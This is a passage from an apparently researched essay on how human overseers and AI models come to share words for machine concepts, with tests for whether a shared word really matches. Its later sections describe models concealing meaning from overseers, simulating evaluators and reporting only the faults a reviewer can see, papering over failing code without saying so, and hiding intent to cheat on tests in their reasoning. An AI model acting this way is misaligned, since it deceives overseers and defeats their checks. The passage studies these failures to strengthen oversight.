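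### Is it teachable, and is it new?

Many of the directions stood for familiar ideas or fitted only a single position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues first tried to teach each candidate to another network:

1. Find more positions where the same direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from worse ones.
2. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of these positions.
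3. Train this student to imitate the finished version on some of the positions.
4. Test it on the rest, and compare it with a student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then checked whether the remaining concepts were new to people. They tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns in the network's activations for AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of patterns for grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of those left after the first filter. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

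The novelty filter shows that a direction plays a larger part in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. It doesn't rule out that people already have the concept, since players may know an idea they rarely get to use.

### Four grandmasters

All four players had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, different for each player, because nobody could tell in advance which concepts people could learn. The players first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

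| Player | Before seeing the examples | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a player moved a bishop to e3, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This looks like a wasted move, but a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. That is normally a bad trade, but here the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed. White stands better with the pawn on h6 and would be lost if it had not advanced. The player had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before seeing the examples, and solved two of four afterwards.

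All four players improved, but the evidence is thin. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but results this mixed imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. If the examples had no effect and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would still have risen about 5% of the time.

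The study also had no control group, and any set of AlphaZero's solutions might have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that top players look for unusual ideas anyway. However, part of the benefit was general even in their student networks. Students trained on one concept's positions also improved on random positions, and by more than students trained on random positions did. To separate this general benefit from learning the concept, researchers could show some players examples of a different concept and then give everyone the same test.

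### What would a name have added?

The players never heard a name for any concept or learned which puzzles illustrated the same one. Schut and colleagues themselves found the concepts hard to name. Another puzzle for the bishop concept begins with a quiet queen move and leads to an unusual pawn sacrifice five moves later. The researchers describe the common idea in a few sentences, but warn that it isn't obvious exactly what the puzzles share and that they may not have captured it. They also looked for connections to concepts that already have names, and found links to "space" (control of more of the board) and "recapture". These links help a player relate the concept to familiar ones, but don't define it.

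Even a label like "A" would have told a player which four examples to compare. It would also have allowed a better test than checking whether the player finds AlphaZero's move, since a player can find the move by calculation without having the concept, or recognise the concept and then miscalculate. The researchers could have asked "Is this position an A?" and compared the player's answers with each position's score along the direction $v$, including positions that look similar but score low. A player who passed would share a word with the researchers, who could then use it to ask about new positions.

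People wouldn't have learned the concept from its name, though. A familiar phrase such as "long manoeuvre" might even have made them think of the wrong cases, which is the usual argument for inventing a new word.

### A model that teaches

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can answer questions. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Been Kim and colleagues propose that a model should teach users its own concepts. It would keep track of what the user knows from turn to turn, and offer explanations and exercises without waiting for the right question. If it didn't track the user's knowledge, it would have to guess what to explain, or explain everything.

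The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that people learn best from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with help. Kim and colleagues apply this idea to chess, suggesting that a language-model version of AlphaZero could find puzzles of this kind for each player.

An imagined lesson based on the two puzzles above might go like this. After seeing the bishop puzzle, a player says the concept must be luring a pawn forward. The model shows him the queen puzzle, in which White lures no pawn. "Then it's any quiet move before an attack," he says. His earlier answers suggest that he judges sacrifices by counting pieces, so the model returns to the bishop puzzle and asks who is better after the queen sacrifice, first with Black's pawn on h6 and then without it. He says White is lost either way. The model plays out both versions, and he sees that the result depends on the pawn. "So the quiet move is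 there to make a later sacrifice work," he says. "Let's call it a slow fuse." The model then gives him three new positions, including one with a quiet move and no sacrifice, and asks which are slow fuses.

This is much closer to the tangram game than neologism learning is, because the player proposes a meaning, the model gives a counterexample, and they correct the meaning together. But "a quiet move that prepares a sacrifice" is the researchers' description, and a language model might just as easily have made it up. The lesson could succeed completely and still teach the player a concept that AlphaZero doesn't have. Comparing the scores from the direction $v$ with the player's answers would reveal this.

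### Different conversations, different lessons

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) raises several problems with this approach. The user's questions become part of the method, so the interpretation depends on how the conversation went. A second player who had begun with the queen puzzle might have ended up with a different idea of a slow fuse. Researchers would struggle to repeat either lesson or to work out which part of it helped. The paper also points out that a model's fluent reasons may not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

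Kim and colleagues anticipated most of this. They suggest the model could write a summary at the end of each conversation so that other people can check and dispute it. Language models could stand in for human learners in early tests, which would make the tests cheaper to repeat. Researchers could judge a lesson by whether the learner can then predict how the concept applies to new cases.

Testing the result is the most convincing of these replies. Thirty players could each have a different conversation and then sort the same new positions. If their answers agree with one another and with the network, it matters little that nobody can repeat the conversations exactly. A summary is less convincing because it only makes the lesson easier to inspect, and the lesson can be wrong even when the summary is clear.

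Kim and colleagues accept that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, much as native speakers can't always state the rules of their grammar. They hope a person and a model could work out the reasons together, with the person proposing cases and both observing what the model does. They also imagine researchers changing a model's internals while it explains itself, so that a false explanation might conflict with the effects of the change. For a model that tries to deceive its user, they recommend inspecting the model directly instead.

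### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Even without a dialogue, an explanation can raise people's confidence far more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

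Explanations helped participants predict GPT-4's answer to a related question when they contained a rule that GPT-4 also applied to that question. Others were convincing but irrelevant. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a plausible detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

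The same experiment is evidence against using language models as stand-ins for people. Across explanations from several models, accuracy at the task rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model, about 15 for a stronger one, and two for people. The language models could decline to predict, which may account for some of the difference. But on the questions that people also answered, the stand-in agreed with them only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that a language model can bypass the explanation, in which case its success is not evidence of whether the explanation is useful.

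Dialogue seems to help people understand explanations. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), people had to choose the most accurate of three networks. All three made the same predictions on the examples shown but for different reasons, so people had to understand the explanations to choose well. They did better after talking to human experts. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) reports that an automated system also improved people's understanding and acceptance of the explanations and their trust in them.

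In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept a chat system's explanations of a predictive model the same and changed only the conversation. Among thirty people who used the system to study the model, those with a better language model in the chat completed their tasks more accurately and in fewer turns. In separate tests, the system with the better language model passed on explanations accurately 92% to 94% of the time. Nobody checked whether the explanations were true of the predictive model, and a better conversation would presumably also help people absorb a false explanation.

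People may also trust the system too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a chat interface with a dashboard. People who used the chat understood the AI system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too heavily, and a chat driven by a language model made this worse. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do.

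One remedy may be to have the learner do some of the explaining. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), people learned about topics from a language model, and they understood more when the model had instructions to adapt to them. People who explained more in their own words also tended to score higher, although the correlation was weak (0.16). The topics weren't the model's own concepts, but an overseer could use the same approach to learn those. If she explains a concept back to the model, either of them may detect a gap in her understanding.

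She should also test herself on more than the case she discussed. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) asks suitable questions in a study of an AI system that scores credit applicants. Participants predict whether an applicant's score would rise or fall if one fact about the applicant changed, and say whether that fact matters most for all applicants. The second question can identify people who have turned an explanation of one case into a general rule.

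None of these studies used dialogue to teach people a new machine concept and then tested whether they could predict it in new cases. Schut and colleagues taught new concepts without dialogue, while the dialogue studies mostly explained single decisions or familiar topics. It is still unknown whether the lesson Kim and colleagues imagine would work.

### Too unfamiliar or too large

Schut and colleagues gave human learning a favourable test. They kept only concepts that another network could learn, and they chose some of the strongest human chess players as students. The players still missed more than half of the final puzzles. They called some of the ideas "very complicated" and hard to spot, even after seeing the solutions. The first version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), warned that such knowledge may be hard to understand or learn from. The networks used to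 select the concepts were earlier versions of AlphaZero that represented chess positions in the same way, so a concept that was easy for them could be much harder for a person.

Some concepts are hard to learn because they are unfamiliar. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers may store the same concepts in a form the researchers' method missed. But if they use different concepts, human words are least suited to describing the layers that most affect the network's choices.

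A teacher can break an unfamiliar concept into steps, but this may not help if the concept is too large. Suppose a machine concept depends on 20 yes-or-no features, with no simpler pattern connecting them. The features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and no lesson can be much shorter than a list of which ones fit the concept. A person could learn a rule that is right in most cases, but would not know where it fails.

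In chess, a player may also understand an idea without being able to tell when it applies. A slow fuse depends on whether a sacrifice works many moves later, and AlphaZero's search compares far more lines than a person can. An overseer could have the same problem with a concept inside a language model. She might know roughly what the word means but need a probe to identify the cases it covers, much as people talk about anaemia but rely on a blood test to detect it.

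Schut and colleagues gave their players a fixed amount of time, and think more time might have led to deeper insights. A grandmaster has good reason to spend weeks on a new idea because the rules of chess will stay the same, but an overseer who spends that long on a concept in one model can't be sure the next model will have it.

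## How can a shared word mislead when neither side intends it?

An overseer and a model can use the same word for weeks to mean different things, without either of them lying. They may never have checked what the other meant by it, or the overseer may have adopted the word from the model. A colleague may have learned it from the overseer's notes, or the model may have changed since.

### Nobody asked

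In the first trial of the tangram game, matchers often asked for more detail. Language models have been much less likely to do this. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations in which one person was teaching, comforting or asking for a donation. They had GPT-3.5 write that person's turns, given the conversation up to that point, and counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". The model's turns were 77.5% less likely than the person's to contain one of these. In the conversations about emotional support, GPT-3.5 never asked what the other person meant, while people did so in 3% of their turns.

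Telling the model to ask questions made it ask too many. In the support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its turns to 42%, compared with 28% for people. The model still often asked at different points than people did. Its agreement with them was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But agreement between people was only 0.36, so there may be no single right moment to ask.

Real conversations show a similar pattern. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines logs of people using OpenAI's models. People asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models in 2% of theirs. The models often acknowledged requests, for example by repeating them, which can give a false impression of understanding. In one set of logs, 12% of users' opening turns were attempts to fix a misunderstanding. After such a turn, the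 chance that the user's next turn was also an attempt to fix one rose to 30%. Some of that increase probably reflects harder tasks rather than one failure causing the next.

These models are old, and assistants now ask clarifying questions more often. The questions help them give better answers but can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions with firm requirements, such as buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. Half of them first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. The researchers prepared the assistant's recommendations in advance, and two of the three that each person saw broke a requirement.

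People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also accepted more of the correct ones, 76% compared with 61%, and spent less time reading, 55 seconds instead of 81. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any recommendation, without much effect on how well they told good ones from bad. Some of that willingness was reasonable, because the recommendations fit the preferences people had just expressed.

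The most worrying result for an overseer is that people accepted a faulty recommendation 60% of the time when the fault lay in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it lay elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock personally, respect the answer, and then suggest a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Similarly, if a model asks whether "velvety" refers to praise or to kindness, the overseer may stop checking that distinction once she has answered. She needs to see the model sort comments that have only one of the two qualities.

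### Yes to any label

A model may also accept a label just because the overseer proposed it. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) had five models solve maths problems and then asked each one, "Shouldn't it be 36?", which was never the correct answer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept at least 98% of their correct answers, while a DeepSeek model kept 69% and a small Mistral model 63%. But GPT-4o also kept more than 70% of its wrong answers when the user questioned them. An overseer therefore learns little from a model's agreement or refusal until she knows how that model responds to good and bad suggestions.

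Some of the problems had no solution. These are more like naming an internal pattern, since the model can't calculate whether "flattery" is the right word. Claude had often answered them anyway. When the user asked only whether it was sure, it withdrew at least 34% of these answers. When the user suggested 36 as the answer, it withdrew 13% and more often gave a new wrong answer. A suggestion from the overseer can make a model less likely to admit that no answer fits.

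Many models tend to side with the user. In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. On average, 102 other models were about as sycophantic, and newer models did not tend to be more so. Even so, the chatbot's advice brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information. An overseer can therefore give little weight to a model's approval of her labels and more to any counterexample it offers.

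A question can also imply that a word has a meaning when it has none. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". When asked what invented terms meant, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered as if they were real 41.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% when asked whether they existed. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) warns that such built-in assumptions can easily bring false information into common ground. The question "How much glow was in your last answer?" similarly assumes that "glow" has a meaning.

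An overseer can test for a misunderstanding over a shared word by asking the model the same questions about that word and about a decoy, a made-up word she has never discussed with it. If the model explains the decoy just as fluently, its explanation of the shared word is very weak evidence that she and the model mean the same thing by it.

### Taking over the model's words

People also defer to computers' choice of words. Brennan describes two experiments from the 1990s in which people looked up facts in a database, typing in one and speaking in the other. They believed they were using a computer system, but the experimenters were simulating it. If someone asked "what college does Aida attend?", the system sometimes answered with the name of her "school". At other times it first asked whether "college" meant "school".

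After the explicit question, people used the system's word at the next opportunity 94% of the time in text and 88% in speech. After the silent substitution, they did so 37% of the time in text and 58% in speech, although the system had evidently understood their own word. People still adopted the system's word 59% of the time in both experiments when questions about other things came in between, so they weren't just echoing the last thing they had read or heard.

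Brennan mentions Justina Ohaeri's suggestion that people adopt a computer's terms to avoid errors, because they expect it to be inflexible. If so, adopting a term is a concession and doesn't show that the person now sees the thing as the system does. Between people, a shared name often marks an agreement about how to view something, so an overseer used to human conversation may mistake her own concession for an agreement.

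In the database, "college" and "school" led to the same entry, so little could go wrong. But suppose an overseer asks a model which comments on essays are flattering, and it replies with a list of "warm" ones. She starts writing "warm" too. They now use the same word in the transcript, but she may still mean flattery while the model sorts by kindness.

When two people use the same word, they are less likely to mean the same thing than it seems. Brennan cites a study by George Furnas and colleagues of a computer program with 25 commands, in which two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time.

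The overseer can test whether she has learned anything from the model by sorting new comments into "warm" and "not warm" before she sees the model's list, then sorting the same comments by whether they are "flattering." If her two lists match, she has probably only replaced one word with the other. If they differ and her "warm" list matches the model's, she has learned something about how the model uses "warm."

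### Reading the first overseer's transcripts

A second overseer may learn the word by reading the first one's conversations with the model. Psychologists call someone in this position an overhearer. A 1989 study by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark compared overhearers with the people a speaker was addressing. According to Madureira and Schlangen's summary in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), conversation partners build their understanding together, whereas overhearers only receive the result. An overhearer who is lost can't stop the conversation to ask a question.

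Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, tested how much being near a conversation helps someone. A director played six trials of the tangram game with one partner and then six with another, using the same figures. During the first six trials, the second partner was in one of four situations. Some sat silently beside the director as part of the group. Some watched the director's figures and heard the conversation on a monitor in the next room. Some sat behind the director, where they could hear everything but not see the figures. The rest did something unrelated elsewhere.

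The table shows what happened when the second partner took over. The last column gives the percentage of figures that the director introduced as if the partner already knew them, with phrases such as "the stair climber".

| Second partner had | Words per figure before the change | Words per figure after it | Time for the first trial | Introduced as known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the director | 9 | 15 | 70 seconds | 86% |
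| Watched and listened from another room | 11 | 23 | 128 seconds | 50% |
| Listened without seeing the figures | 10 | 46 | 217 seconds | 18% |
| Been absent | 8 | 30 | 196 seconds | 10% |

Listeners who heard six trials of conversation without seeing the figures were no better off than newcomers who had heard none of it. Directors even used more words with these listeners than with the newcomers. The listeners had heard "the stair climber" many times but didn't know what that figure looked like.

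Partners who had watched on the monitor had the same information as those who had sat beside the director, but their first trial took almost twice as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that a speaker can't be sure somebody in another room was paying attention. If so, part of the delay came from the director's caution, and the partner may have known more than the director assumed. Each situation had only eight groups, and the groups with the monitor came from a different university. Errors were rare throughout, so not having taken part mostly made partners slower. But each partner could talk to the director and ask questions, which the reader of a transcript can't do.

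A second overseer who reads transcripts without the essay comments is like the partner who listened but couldn't see, because she reads "velvety" 40 times without seeing what it referred to. If the transcripts include the comments and show how the model sorted them, she is more like the partner with the monitor. She should join some of the conversations herself if possible.

She may also fail to see where the first overseer was unsure. Madureira and Schlangen had three people read records of a drawing game and decide at 90 points whether they would ask for clarification. The original player had asked at half of these points, while the readers would have asked at 36% to 85%. Agreement among the readers was 0.18, where 0 is chance, and adding the original player's decisions lowered the average to 0.06. This was a small pilot study, but it suggests that readers are poor at guessing when a participant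 needed to ask.

The first overseer can test whether the word works for someone else by writing a definition, adding a few examples, and having the second overseer sort new comments. The second overseer shouldn't know how anyone else sorted them, and neither should an AI model that takes her place. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that earlier scores compromise an AI judge's independence. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), AI judges compared two summaries by the same language model, one of which was falsely labelled as the work of an older kind of system. With ordinary instructions, the labels alone shifted 29% to 51% of the judges' probability towards the choice that the labels favoured.

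### The word stays but the referent moves

An AI system can slip back to a meaning of a word that its overseer has already corrected. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, describe a user who wants to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant takes this to mean a board meeting. The user explains that the review is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still sounds written for a board.

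To measure the effect, Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash the same information in different orders. Pro succeeded in 50% of tasks when the clarification came first and 43% when the ambiguous request came first. Flash succeeded in 55% and 46%, respectively. The answers showed fewer traces of the first interpretation after an explicit instruction to discard it, which suggests that the interpretation itself was part of the problem. Order can also matter for other reasons, such as the extra weight models give to recent text. An overseer who first defines "velvety" as "flattering" and later changes the definition to "warm" would do better to start a new conversation with the corrected definition.

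Many systems summarize old conversations to save space, which adds another risk. According to Lin and colleagues, a summary can record one reading of an ambiguous request as if the user had confirmed it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether agreements survive when a system compresses them into memory and uses them in a later session. An overseer who relies on such a memory should check that it keeps the examples and open questions along with the definition.

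A probe can go wrong after further training even though none of its numbers have changed. Suppose the probe's direction originally matched the model's direction for flattery exactly, and training then turns the model's direction by an angle $\theta$. If everything else stays the same, the gap between the average scores of flattering and other comments becomes

$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} \times \cos\theta$$

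Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 4 for the flattering comments and 0 for the others. If the overseer flags every comment above 2, she catches 98% of the flattery and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. After a 60-degree turn, the flattering comments average only 2, so she catches half of them, while the false alarms stay at 2%. She sees fewer alerts and no more false alarms than before, just as she would if the model had learned to flatter less.

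Some tools keep working after small changes, as natural language autoencoders did after light retraining, but an overseer still has to test the words that matter to her.

Training can also make a model less likely to check what people mean. In a 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues followed a small open model, Mistral 7B, through training on preferred and rejected answers. As training went on, its choices about when to ask for clarification, follow up or acknowledge matched people's less and less. The data may explain this, since only 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Less checking makes a change in what a word refers to less likely to come up in conversation, though it doesn't cause such a change.

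A new version of a model may treat unfamiliar words differently from the previous one. When Jung and Gonen asked when an invented term had originated, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered as if the term were real 7% of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did so 14% of the time. When they asked what the term meant, the rate rose less, from 37% to 42%. An overseer whose model passed a decoy test would therefore have to repeat the test on the next version.

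She may have to find the concept again as well. A probe, a steering vector and the embedding of a new word are all lists of numbers specific to one model, and a model trained from scratch may represent the same concept with quite different numbers. She can keep the cases that defined the word, including the borderline ones, and use some to look for the concept in the new model and the rest to check whether she has found the same one.

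### A checking procedure

An overseer can combine these tests into a procedure of four steps. For "velvety", it would go like this:

1. **New cases.** She collects comments that she has never discussed with the model. Some should separate the likeliest meanings, such as comments that are flattering but cool. Others should be random, at least 59 of them if she wants a 95% chance of including a difference that affects one case in 20. She sorts them before seeing the model's answers. This step catches assumed understanding, and it also shows whether she has merely adopted the model's word. If an AI judge predicts the model's answers for her, she should include cases where the right answer differs from the one in the example, because Hong and Roth found that such judges often just repeat the earlier answer.
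2. **A fresh overseer.** A colleague receives the definition and a few examples, then sorts the same comments without seeing anyone's verdicts. This catches a word that works only for the people who took part in the original conversation.
3. **A sham history.** Three fresh copies of the model sort the comments. One has the real conversation in its input, one has a conversation of similar length about another word, and one has a version in which the overseer proposed a rival meaning for the same examples. If the second copy does as well as the first, the conversation taught the model nothing about the word. The sham pairs in the tangram game served the same purpose. If the third accepts the rival meaning just as readily, the model's agreement with the first was probably deference. A decoy word in each conversation shows whether the model will explain anything it is asked about.
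4. **A causal intervention.** A researcher changes the internal pattern while leaving the text the same, and checks whether the model's use of "velvety" and its behaviour change as expected. An equally large change in a random direction serves as a comparison. This catches a word that fits the texts but misdescribes the pattern inside the model, as "evil" did for a vector that also covered dread.

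To catch drift, she repeats the steps after further training, with each new version, and whenever the model starts a different kind of work. She should keep some of the old cases unchanged so that she can compare results, and keep them out of the training data. She also needs new cases from any new kind of work.

A word that fails one step may still be useful. If only the fresh overseer fails, the definition probably needs better examples. If the second copy in step 3 does as well as the first, the word may still be a good one that the model already understood. If a word passes everything except the causal intervention, the overseer can still use it to sort comments, but not to ask the model why it wrote them.

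## How could a model exploit a shared vocabulary?

A listener who lets the speaker go on signals that she has understood. This signal can be wrong in two ways that look the same in a transcript. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, she may have misunderstood without noticing, or she may be "using the signal to deceive" because she wants to seem to understand when she doesn't.

An overseer who watches a model use an agreed word correctly a hundred times can't tell from this whether the model uses the word for the internal pattern she had in mind or has just learned when she expects to hear it. Ordinary training can produce the second result even if the model has no plan to deceive her.

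### Hiding from an overhearer

People sometimes use shared words to keep a third person from understanding. Herbert Clark and E. F. Schaefer's *Concealing one's meaning from overhearers* (1987) compared partners who tried to hide their meaning with partners who didn't mind who understood them. Concealment depends on a private key, something that both partners know and the overhearer doesn't. For example, two friends looking at photographs of buildings can call one "where you lost your bike", and a stranger with the same photographs can't tell which one they mean. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark list the study among those that support the collaborative account of reference, so hiding a meaning seems to work through the same process as sharing one.

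An overseer who reads messages that one model writes for another is an overhearer. Two copies of a model have learned almost all the same things, and they could use much of that shared knowledge as a private key to hide their meaning from her. This makes a hidden code possible, but it isn't evidence that they have one. When the overseer talks to the model herself, she is its partner in the conversation, and it could mislead her without a key by using an agreed word wrongly where she can't check.

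### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a model could come to do this. An AI system operates the defences of a vault with a diamond in it, and the owners watch through a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out the series whose predicted picture the owners would like best. Some of these actions are too complicated for the owners to follow. One series might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. To predict that picture correctly, the system must somehow have represented the swap or the tampering. The problem is how to train it to report this to the owners.

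The obvious way to get honest answers from a model is to train it on questions about simple cases, where people know the answers, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways of answering that this training could produce. A direct translator puts what the model represents into human terms. If the model represents the world as a list of what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond in the list and reports that it is in the vault, or in a robber's bag. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the camera picture and reports that. Both give the same answers in every case that people can judge, so training on those cases does not favour the translator.

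ARC, the research centre that published the report, sees the main difficulty as learning to map between how a model represents the world and how a person does. An overseer who wants a reliable word for a machine concept needs a small part of that mapping.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give precise definitions of the two ways of answering. In simplified notation, for a question about some fact $Y$,

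$$a_{\text{honest}} = \arg\max_y P_M(Y=y \mid O_M), \qquad a_{\text{sim}} = \arg\max_y P_E(Y=y \mid O_E)$$

$O_M$ is what the model observes, and $P_M$ is the probability it gives to each possible answer. $O_E$ and $P_E$ are the corresponding observations and probabilities for the evaluator, the person or program that marks the answers. An honest model gives its own best guess, while a simulator gives what would be the evaluator's best guess. An honest model can still be mistaken, so honesty is different from truthfulness.

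### One word, two rules

Suppose an overseer works with a model that repairs faulty software. They use the word "papered" for a repair that makes the tests pass but leaves the fault in place. She reads 1,000 short repairs and recognises all 100 that are papered. The model could have learned to apply the word whenever it represents the fault as still there, or whenever she would find the fault on reading the repair. Both rules classify all 1,000 repairs correctly.

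Then the model moves on to 500 long repairs. Fifty are papered, but she would recognise only ten of these by reading them. A model that follows the first rule flags all 50. A model that follows the second flags only those ten. She reads the ten and confirms every flag, then reads the other 490 and finds nothing wrong, so she records a perfect score. The honest model looks much worse to her, because 40 of its 50 flags seem to be false alarms. If she trained it on her verdicts, she would teach it to stop reporting the faults she can't see.

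Her mistakes during the first stage matter too. Suppose she had always overlooked papered repairs in configuration files, and five of the short repairs were of this kind. The honest model would then agree with her on 995 of the 1,000 cases, and the simulator would agree with her on all of them. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" model will simulate the evaluator. A robustly capable model gives the highest-scoring answers under any change in its circumstances, which no real model does.

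Their second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor some robustly capable models over others, it may still produce the simulator, though the theorem gives no probability for this. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that models might learn honest reporting more easily, because the information is already in the model, but they also showed why nobody can count on it.

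Both theorems assume that the person and the model already share a language in which every question clearly refers to one thing. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption excludes cases where nothing in the model's picture of the world matches the question. An overseer trying to establish a word faces both problems at once. If the model doesn't flag a papered repair, it may be simulating her, or it may always have understood "papered" differently.

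### Pressure without a plan

Training can also change the model's descriptions. Suppose the company notices the word "papered" in many of the model's reports and subtracts half a point from the reward each time it appears. A repair that passes the tests earns one point. Papering always passes them, and a real attempt to remove the fault passes 60% of the time.

| What the model does | Average reward before | Average reward after |
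|---|---|---|
| Tries to remove the fault | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Papers over it and says so | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Papers over it and says nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The company wanted to move the model from the second row to the first, but the third row scores highest. The model doesn't have to think about the overseer to end up there. Training tries many slightly different responses and strengthens those that score well, and reports without the word score better.

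Something similar happened in 2025, when Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding model whenever its written reasoning showed that it intended to cheat on its tests. After enough of this training, the model often still cheated but no longer wrote that it meant to.

Rewarding short messages that work, as in the games that trained a model to shorten its names, can push words away from their ordinary meanings if no person has to understand them. If two models use ten short words to signal which of ten internal states is active, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign one word to each state. All work equally well, but at most one gives every word its usual meaning. If some of the states need a long description in English, a reward for brevity will favour a code over the description.

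Researchers saw codes of this kind in the 2010s, when they trained simple programs to cooperate and let them develop their own messages. The programs in *Translating Neuralese* (2017) exchanged lists of numbers in order to pick out colours or birds, or to drive without colliding. To translate a message $m$, the researchers looked for the English expression $e$ that would leave a listener with the most similar beliefs about what the sender had seen:

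$$\text{translation}(m) = \arg\min_e \, D\big(B(m),\, B(e)\big)$$

$B$ stands for the listener's beliefs after receiving the message and $D$ for the difference between two sets of beliefs. If a program sent the same message for several bluish greens, "teal" might be the closest match. Translating this way worked better than a standard machine translation method. The researchers used a simple statistical model to estimate what people would take an English expression to mean. The model agreed with people 83% of the time for colours and 77% for both birds and driving.

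So an unreadable code may still be translatable. But the researchers knew which colour each program had been shown, and could compare that with its messages. To do the same for messages about internal states, the overseer would first need a reliable way to identify those states. The programs also had nothing to gain from preventing translation.

Language models start from human language, so a full private code is less likely, but their wording can still drift. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3, now an old model. Ordinary words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "watchers" kept appearing where they made little sense. "Watchers" sometimes seemed to mean whoever might be checking the model's work. The cause of this well-documented usage is unclear. Training had rewarded o3 for good results, and strange phrases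 may have survived because they did no harm. They may also have acquired a stable meaning for the model.

Plug-in evaluation is one way to test whether "vantage" carries meaning in the model's reasoning. A researcher could delete the word, or replace it with an ordinary word of similar meaning, and let the model continue. If its answers stay the same, the word was probably filler. If they change in a regular way, the word affects the reasoning, and the researcher can try to establish what it means. Even a private meaning wouldn't show that the model intended to hide it, just as technical jargon isn't usually meant to keep outsiders from understanding.

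### What current models can do

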